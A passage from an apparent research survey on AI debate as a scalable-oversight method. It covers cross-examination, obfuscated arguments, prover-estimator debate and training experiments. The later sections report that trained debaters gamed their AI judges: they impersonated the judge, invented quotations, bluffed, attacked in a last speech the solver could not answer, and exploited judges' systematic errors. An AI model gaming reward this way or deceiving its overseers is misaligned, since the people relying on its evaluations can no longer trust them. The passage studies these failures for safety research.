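- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater objects to the earlier step, because the air doesn't sink lower in the water. It escapes.
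- **Sometimes one and sometimes the other.** The honest debater quotes two contradictory answers, and the judge needs no physics to see the contradiction.
- **Neither, or no clear answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question, and if that fails, quotes the replies to show that the opponent is being evasive.

The same method settles the dispute about primes. The dishonest debater claimed there are two primes between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the primes are 5 and 7, but then 5 has probably already been counted among the primes up to 5. If it doesn't include 5, the only prime is 7. In the write-up's example, the copy answers that 5 is excluded, which makes the claim false.

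Cross-examination fixes the meaning of a term first, so the judge has one false step to assess instead of two half-true ones. The judge must still recognise the flaw.

Cross-examination also has mathematical support. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. If copies of a debater answer consistently about every small part of such a solution, it is as if the debater had written out the whole solution.

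In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the idea in a more realistic setting, where the honest debater's computing power is limited. One debater writes out a long chain of reasoning, the other names the step where it goes wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that the number of human judgements required doesn't grow with the length of the chain. They also point out that copying is easy with a language model, because you only need to ask it the question without the debate's earlier messages. Their proofs allow human judgement to be random, but the paper leaves open what happens if people consistently get certain questions wrong, as someone with a poor grasp of floating might.

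### What the team tested and what it assumed

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team used substitutes such as backtracking. If a debater answered a question about an earlier phrase in a way the opponent hadn't expected, the two went back to the round where the phrase first appeared, settled its meaning and restarted the debate from there. Backtracking depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

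They also designed a version with teams of two but had not yet tried it when they wrote it up. A debater's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed phrase and says what it means. The questioner's partner then sees this explanation and the debater's own, and wins the debate by guessing which came from the person with less information. A reader of the write-up noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always demand this test, because a blind guess succeeds half the time.

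There is little evidence that cross-examination works. Barnes and colleagues say that it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they give no accuracy figures and don't say whether judges reached the 90% target. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had done. In August 2020, Barnes was still looking for people skilled at argument and deception to play dishonest debaters against trained honest ones. The judges, screened workers from Mechanical Turk, would get five minutes for the final round. That December, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* listed cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity, but by then they were more worried about arguments too large for either debater to check.

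The image game in the original debate proposal gives some indirect support for making debaters commit to their meanings in advance. The honest side won more often when the liar had to name a digit at the start, and Irving and colleagues explain that this kind of commitment reduces the number of arguments the honest side has to answer. But committing to one of ten digits is far simpler than committing to the meaning of every phrase in an argument about physics.

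Cross-examination also depends on strong assumptions about the debaters. The honest debater has to decide which step to attack, and is supposed to predict correctly how the opponent's copies will answer. This is plausible if both debaters are copies of the same model, but not if they are different models or two people. The copies must also make specific claims. Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest strategy might still succeed by mixing evasion with inconsistency. They also suspected that the game has no stable solution, since a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent while agreeing with its own copies.

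The judge is told to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so a contradiction reveals the liar. This seems risky if honest debaters sometimes misspeak, because the dishonest debater can cross-examine too. Suppose copies of an honest debater misstate their meaning 5% of the time. If the opponent asks ten times and shows the judge only the worst answer, the chance of getting at least one slip is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers would be safer.

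Little testing seems to have followed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) reports that most experiments up to then had used the hidden stories and simple formats. It says that cross-examination punishes debaters for claims that contradict each other, which a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, doesn't do, and it suggests combining the two. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (May 2026) describes the 2020 line of work as worth revisiting with current models.

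### True claims that mislead, and other defects

Structured rounds allowed a dishonest debater to mislead the judge with only true claims. Suppose the debater says that the ice sinks lower once the air has escaped, and that pushing a block of ice deeper into a full tub makes the tub overflow. Together these claims wrongly suggest that the tub will overflow, because they leave out the water that flows into the hole. The honest debater has to pick one of them to dispute, even though both are true.

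The team responded by letting the debaters argue about the implication itself. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. The team also had both debaters build their own cases at the same time, because it had noticed that honest debaters did worse when they only attacked an opponent's misleading way of breaking down the problem.

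Debaters could also exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. On a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater would gain about 0.02 points on the honest one each time the claim was true and lose about 5.3 each time it was false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater would gain about 2 points and lose more than 10.

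A dishonest debater who could choose the next topic might also stall by returning to the same question forever. The team therefore deducted a small part of the debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can recover the lost points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who is stalling keeps losing points.

### Would argumentation theory have supplied the remedies?

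Most of these defects correspond to something in the older theories:

| Defect | OpenAI's remedy | Closest rule or question |
|---|---|---|
| Evading an objection | Structured rounds | Burden of proof rule |
| Changing the meaning of a phrase | Cross-examination of a copy | Usage rule; "What did E actually assert?" |
| True claims with a misleading implication | A debate about the implication | Validity and argument scheme rules |
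| Exaggerated confidence | A score that punishes confident mistakes | None of the ten rules; the Bayesian account |
| Asking the same question for ever | A charge for choosing the topic | None of the ten rules |

The theory comes closest to supplying the remedy when the defect is a misleading implication. The validity rule lets debaters criticize the step from premises to conclusion itself, and Boudry and colleagues' account implies that an opponent should state a hidden inference and attack it. Someone designing a debate from either source could easily have included a question about the implication from the start.

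The burden of proof rule correctly assigns fault for evasion, but it helps only if somebody notices it. Damer's test suggested that judges would notice an unanswered objection even in an unfamiliar subject, but in the free-text debates they often lost track of such objections. Aristotle's contests addressed this problem by normally requiring the answerer to reply yes or no, and structured rounds serve much the same purpose.

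Shifting meanings are the hardest case. The usage rule forbids confusing ambiguity. Walton's theory has no standard questions for equivocation, but one of his questions about expert opinion, what the expert actually asserted, is almost exactly what the honest debater needed to ask. The honest debaters could see the double meaning and knew what to ask about it. They still had difficulty because the opponent could choose an answer after seeing their line of attack.

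Hamblin came closer to a solution with formal dialogues in which each speaker has a "commitment store", a public record of the statements they have accepted. This would stop a debater from denying an earlier claim, but it wouldn't settle what the claim meant. "The iceberg's displacement increases" could stay in the store under either meaning. Making the record precise enough to settle the meaning would again require the endless list of claims that Barnes gave up on.

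So the team could have learned from the theory that they should hold debaters to one meaning, but not how to do it when one side gains by refusing. The method they found depends on saving a copy of a debater and questioning that copy without access to what the debater learned afterwards. Theorists writing about human arguments had no reason to consider this.

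## One false step in a long argument: the obfuscated arguments problem

Cross-examination can hold a dishonest debater to one meaning, but the debater can still win with an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments in debates about physics puzzles. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither can say where it is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no solution.

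### The factors of a large number

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. A computer can quickly show that it does, using a test that detects factors without finding them. Finding the factors is very hard, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty.

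The honest debater reports the result of the test and defends the test by arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell whether such claims are true could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. In a version from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of the claims are false.

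Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than finding a factor, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence that the proof is correct. But the difference in difficulty isn't always so obvious, and mathematicians have sometimes believed an incorrect proof for years.

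### Trees of physics claims

The more worrying examples are arguments for wrong answers to puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree with the wrong answer, such as "It speeds up", at the top. The claims below it are simpler and together imply it, and each of them has simpler claims below it in turn. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the error except to read every claim. At the early branches, it wasn't even clear which half of the tree contained the error. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make such an argument about every physics question they were studying.

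The honest arguments were also long. Some had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument tree was written out. The debaters gave nearly the same probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the tree, and the widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

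The team gave no figures for how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the errors, the team replied that it hadn't tested this systematically.

### The arithmetic of long arguments

Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, and exactly one is false. If nobody knows which, a judge with time to check five can only pick them at random, and will find the false one 5% of the time.

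A judge who finds no error in five steps learns almost nothing about whether the argument is sound. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one false step. A sound argument always passes five checks, and a flawed one passes 95% of the time. After five passes, the probability that the argument is sound is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51%. The judge would have to check 89 steps to become 90% sure.

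Suppose an honest debater presents 100 true steps, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, sure of the whole argument. To be 90% sure of the whole, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of every step, in a subject the judge doesn't know.

### Why the two cases look alike

An honest debater facing a long, obfuscated argument can say only that it must contain an error somewhere, without being able to point to it. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the other debater calls the argument trustworthy. Checking a single step is unlikely to help the judge tell the two cases apart, because the step will certainly be right in the sound argument and almost certainly right in the obfuscated one.

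Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but the same is true of some honest ones. They also don't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but an honest argument may not either. A physicist may see the answer to a puzzle at once because she has solved hundreds of others. To convince a layperson, she has to replace that experience with a chain of small steps, and she may be no better than her opponent at finding an error in such a chain. She may also sense that her opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but this is hard to justify to a layperson.

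So exposing the defect fails at the first step. The honest debater has nothing specific to explain, unlike the debater who could see the double meaning of "the iceberg".

### Which fallacy is it?

The closest textbook fallacy is composition, inferring that a whole has some property because each of its parts has it. A judge commits it by reasoning that each step is almost certainly right, so the whole argument is too. But a judge who avoids the fallacy will also doubt the honest debater's argument, even though all 100 of its steps are true.

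Johnson and Blair's tests have the same weakness. Every step the judge sees is relevant and looks acceptable. If the judge treats each step as only 99% likely, the steps together give insufficient support, but this is also true of the honest argument. The dishonest argument differs in having one false premise that nobody can find.

The burden of proof rule seems more promising because it requires debaters to defend their positions, but the dishonest debater can defend nearly every step, since nearly every step is true. Someone designing a debate also has to choose where to put the burden. False arguments will usually win if the critic has to produce the error, and true arguments will lose if the debater making the argument has to rule out every possible error.

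The Bayesian account comes closest to explaining the problem. Anyone defending a long argument relies on an argument from ignorance, that it contains no error because nobody has found one. As with the drug tests, the strength of this inference depends on how thorough the search was. A critic would very likely find an error in a short proof that experts can read, but not in a false claim about the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano count an argument as obfuscated only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent should have been able to find a flaw in the honest argument. The judge therefore needs to know how likely a critic was to find an error if there was one, but has no good way to estimate this.

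### Claims that cost more to refute than to make

An honest debater who knows exactly what is wrong with an argument can still run out of time to show it. Kovařík and Carey (2019) modeled this mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The debaters take turns revealing true facts, and the judge updates correctly on each one but considers only a fixed number.

Some questions are unfair in this model because the true answer takes longer to support. Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts work, and the judge thinks each part has a 50% chance of working. Each debater can report on ten parts. If the machine does work, the honest debater can show that ten parts work, but the judge will still put the chance that all 20 do at 1 in 1,024, so the dishonest debater can win just by talking about something else.

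Kovařík and Carey also describe "distracting evidence", which seems decisive until somebody explains it away. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for example, the dishonest debater might truthfully say that an inspector found cracks in it. The honest debater must then use a turn to explain that engineers have repaired them. If each distraction takes several turns to answer, the dishonest debater can stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. This is a failure at the second step of exposure, and a longer debate could fix it.

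Debate works better in the model when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer. Their effects then add up, and it doesn't matter who speaks first. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest that if swapping the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

### Earlier attempts at a solution

Debaters can avoid obfuscated arguments by writing out every step, as in the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, but only if the full argument is short enough to write. Suppose an AI can answer a question in 1,000 steps, but a person can follow each step only after the AI has broken it into 1,000 smaller ones. The full argument then has a million steps. The debaters would need to write only 2,000 if the opponent could pick out the bad step among the first 1,000, but with an obfuscated argument the opponent can't.

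*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a test of whether debaters can answer the questions on which their arguments depend. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the product. If the copy claims there are no factors, the opponent can prove it wrong. The test doesn't work for every kind of problem, because it can be too hard to make up new examples that have known answers and look like the real ones. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know".

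### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a method that moves the burden of finding an error. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, judges how plausible her claims are:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
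4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In every round but the last, the scoring compares Bob's probability for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it compares Bob's probability with the person's verdict. Alice gains points in proportion to the gap if it is in the direction she named, and loses points if it is in the other direction. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob's probabilities are checked against the truth.

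In the argument with one false step in 100, Bob can say, without having to find the error, that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These claims are consistent because one false step is enough to make the argument fail. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she will probably pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

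But suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob lies by giving the same numbers. Although he is completely wrong about the conclusion, Alice can't show that he is off by more than one point on any step. An honest Alice also gains almost nothing, so the method fails to reward a true argument.

### The stability condition

To win with a true answer, Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive a few mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this condition stability. If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

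P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

must hold for some number ρ, however the errors are combined. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

An argument from many studies can have a much lower ρ. Suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and 66 out of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66 ÷ 17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies favoured the drug, a single flawed one would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50.

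Alice needs a stable argument to win with a true answer, but if she lies, Bob can keep her average score low whether or not her argument is stable. The method is therefore safe in that it rejects doubtful arguments, but it also rejects some true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

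The theorem has two other limits. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy from the true answers, so it doesn't show how Bob could learn it. The bound on the amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, this factor is already about a billion, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for a split into 99 studies. An earlier version of the theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which has since been corrected.

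### A simpler version and a proven limit

The researchers who corrected the error then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler method, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which parts of her argument are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and if ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. In the example with 66 favourable studies, he picks one of the 66 and, if the majority claim is false, has at least a 26% chance of picking one that Alice has misrepresented.

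| | Original debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the claim | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Who assigns probabilities to its parts | Nobody | Bob | Nobody |
| Who picks the next part to debate | Bob | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Who has to show an error | Bob | Alice, in Bob's probabilities | Bob, by random checks |
| A chain of 100 necessary steps | Usually wins, even if one step is false | Gains almost nothing, even if all are true | Loses if the limit on ρ is below 100 |

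If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of exposing her, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the minimum chance is 1 in 64. If each split produced 99 parts and all of them were necessary, it would be about 1 in 970,000. This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier one held only on average.

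Li and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better. Any method that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions needs roughly ρᵈ questions to find the error reliably. This supports the pessimistic view from 2020, because clever rules alone can't remove the need to check most of a long chain. A better method would need a further assumption, perhaps a limit on what Alice can compute.

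### How much does this solve?

In comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that the method doesn't solve her original examples, because stability rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case based on debate, suggested that the finding that obfuscated arguments threaten the method's usefulness but not its safety was significant. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem this way, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

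Barnes seems right about her examples. The problem was telling a sound chain of 100 steps from a flawed one, and the new methods reward neither. They still improve on distrusting every long argument, because they can accept one that rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

The usefulness of this method depends on how many true answers have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Barnes thought that honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they ask whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. Irving also acknowledged that the method assumes debaters of similar ability. A much stronger Alice might know where the error is and steer the debate away from it.

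Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that if people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, Alice can lead the debate to a claim of that kind, since she writes the parts and chooses among them. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue. The proofs take the judge's final verdict as the standard of truth, so they don't protect against a fallacy that fools the judge in the last round.

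### Tests since 2020

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Guan and Hou used reading questions from QuALITY, the source of the earlier story debates, and trained two copies of a small one-billion-parameter model as prover and estimator. Larger models replaced the human judge. Training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models instead learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges.

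Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find the honest strategies that exist in theory, and that the small size of the models is not the only reason. The first point is plausible, because the theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The second is hard to establish with models this weak, since the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the AI judge's verdicts directly rather than to win the game, so their set-up differed from the theorem's.

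No published experiment appears to have tested the method with human judges. Irving thinks that most debate experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Pfau suggested a debate over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could then present a different but correct proof, and the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook was unlikely to use it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and a high accuracy target like the 90% her team had set.

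## Debaters trained to win: which defects reward pressure selects

In most experiments on AI debate, the debaters are people or language models following instructions, and they have not been trained to win. Training debaters on the judge's verdicts makes bad arguments more common when the judge misses them, so a list of common fallacies may describe untrained debaters better than trained ones.

A standard formula shows how large the change can be. Suppose training rewards a debater for winning and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

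new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(w/β)

where w is how often a kind of argument wins and β is the strength of the penalty. Say a dishonest debater distorts the opponent's position in 20% of its speeches and invents a quotation in 1%. The distortions win 30% of the time and the invented quotations 80%. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the invented quotations by e⁵, or about 148, relative to the distortions, so they end up about seven times as common. Anyone who had surveyed the untrained debater would have worried about the wrong defect. As Wells and colleagues (2026) point out in a research update on debate training, real training can also reach behaviour that the original model had almost no chance of producing.

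The formula applies to sound arguments too. If a debater can choose its answer, and honest arguments for true answers win most often, training will favour honesty. But a debater assigned to attack a correct answer can't choose to defend it instead.

### Maths problems and a weaker judge

The main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. One model learned to act as both a solver, which answered a competition-style maths problem, and a critic, which argued in 50 to 150 words that the solution was wrong. An AI judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

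The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and never saw the correct answers. It could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The debater, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team compared three kinds of training:

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
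| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic, whereas without one the solver's accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. This stability is useful because a developer without correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Some of it may come from slower training, though, since the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

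An earlier experiment also found a benefit from having an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories hidden from the judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant brought no such gain.

### The bad arguments that survived

Without a critic, DeepMind's solver learned to include comments made to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also skipped steps, adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

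A stronger judge may not prevent this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason step by step scored well by producing outputs that fooled those judges. The outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark with a different AI judge.

When DeepMind's experiment included a critic, the solver stopped impersonating the judge but still took shortcuts. The team doesn't fully understand why. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

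The quibbles persisted through training even though they rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. When the solution is correct, a critic who concedes earns almost nothing, while one whose quibble wins a single vote out of eight earns 0.125. So when a debater has no better argument, training can preserve a defect that the judge usually catches. This is also why the critic, which often conceded early in training, rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

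The critic's arguments were much worse when it had no word limit or faced a weaker judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew very long and it won on almost every problem. When the team weakened the judge, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply helped a good deal. Accuracy with the weakened judge was then almost the same as with the normal judge and no rebuttal, although the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

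The team also tried telling both debaters to mislead the judge. The solver soon ignored this instruction and went back to solving problems correctly, because that won more often. Honesty did not help the critic facing the weakened judge win, and training did not stop that critic from inventing errors.

### A critic with the last word

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and debaters based on Qwen3-30B, a model with about four times as many parameters. They used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. In one version, the critic spoke, the solver replied and the critic spoke again.

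The solver's answers improved more with a critic than without one. But after the first 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it first said that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this trend but didn't stop it. Each version was run only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

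AI judges usually err by accepting wrong answers rather than by rejecting correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrongly accepted answers made up roughly 60 to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges. A critic rewarded only for rejections can evidently push a judge too far the other way, so that it rejects correct answers.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which let the critic speak last and gave it no incentive to be honest. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show are spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. They also note that a developer may want to use only the solver after training, in which case a dishonest critic does less harm as long as the solver's answers keep improving.

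This table compares the learned behaviours with the closest categories in the theories of fallacy:

| Learned behaviour | Closest category | Did the AI judge catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as the judge | Starting point rule | Seldom, without a critic |
| Very long critiques | None | Seldom |
| Invented quotations from the solution | Standpoint rule | Often not, when weakened |
| Condemning a solution without a real error | Burden of proof rule | Often not |
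| Agreeing, then attacking in the last speech | Starting point rule | Often not |
| Quibbling about the problem's wording | Relevance rule | Usually |

The discussion rules cover most of these behaviours, but the prediction that judges will catch misconduct visible in the transcript fails here. The weaker judges could have exposed an invented quotation by comparing it with the solution a few lines above, and could have seen that the critic had contradicted itself, but they didn't use this evidence.

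Tests with ordinary fallacies would have given little warning. The eight AI judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) missed only about 1 to 12% of planted fallacies, after a correction for chance. These were different judges, but a good score on such a test is weak evidence of how a judge would do against a debater that has spent thousands of rounds looking for something the test left out.

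### Did the critic learn to expose flaws?

DeepMind's critic stopped improving fairly early, so the team tested why. They first rewarded it only for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this accurately. Then they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore learn to find wrong answers, the first of the three steps of exposure, but had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. The 150-word limit may also have hurt, since a subtle error can take longer to explain.

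It isn't clear that training the critic helps much more than just having one. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and keeping those that did best with an AI judge. This raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy, and selecting the most successful critiques as well brought no significant further gain. Ten questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit, however. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, an untrained critic did no better than no critic, which suggests that training matters.

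*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested what a judge does with a critique. It trained no debaters, but measured how accurately AI judges labelled answers, and those labels are what a training run would use as its reward. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. The gains below are in macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers:

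| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
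| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said, while the judges in the other two pairs mostly summarised it. The gap between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern, since the last pair has a wider gap than the third. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself 67 to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16 to 31%.

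A judge that only summarises objections will reward a critic for how an objection sounds, so bluffing works. The explanation is still tentative because there were only five pairs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported the same split in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, with maths problems included. A commenter on the paper noted that each debater and judge came from the same family of models and might overlook the same errors, which the researchers thought was likely.

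### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

Training is especially good at finding systematic errors, which a judge makes whenever a certain kind of claim comes up. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates these from random errors. He treats the human judge as a function that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly averages out random errors, but it doesn't help if the most likely answer is wrong.

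Suppose a judge gets 10% of claims wrong. If the errors are random, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to about 3%. Now suppose the judge always gets the same 10% wrong. If a dishonest debater can rest the case on any one of 20 unrelated claims, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that the judge gets at least one of them wrong. Both judges would score 90% on an ordinary accuracy test.

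This threatens the claim that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest, one of the four claims on which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* rests. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and argue that the cognitive and social sciences should help remove them.

Juries are one possible remedy, because a debater then has to find a claim that fools most of the jurors. If three jurors each independently misjudge a random 10% of claims, the debater's chance of having a suitable claim among the 20 falls from 88% to 43%. With nine jurors, it falls below 2%. But if all the jurors misjudge the same claims, a risk that Carro and colleagues' human panels illustrated, the chance stays at 88% regardless of the number of jurors.

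AI judges seem to be poor jurors for this reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI judges was the same wrong answer. Some of these cases may reflect mistakes in the answer key, but no jury reliably beat the best single judge on any test set. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks whether developers should give more weight to verdicts that human raters are confident about. This could help with guesses and careless errors, but would make matters worse wherever raters are confidently wrong.

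### From AI judges to people

Some of these tricks would probably fail with people. A person knows which comments she wrote, so a solver would struggle to pass off its own text as hers. The harsh tone that swayed Llama might even backfire, since perceived anger put readers off in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. People can also learn, so a judge who discovers one invented quotation will start checking the others, whereas the AI judges in these experiments saw the same trick thousands of times without changing.

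Length is more likely to sway both human and AI judges. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that both tend to prefer longer answers, and their own estimate also suggests that human judges do. A hurried person may also resemble DeepMind's weakened judge, which had to decide without thinking the problem through. People also have blind spots that language models lack, such as never having heard of Concorde, and an experiment with an AI judge would not show how well a trained debater could exploit them.

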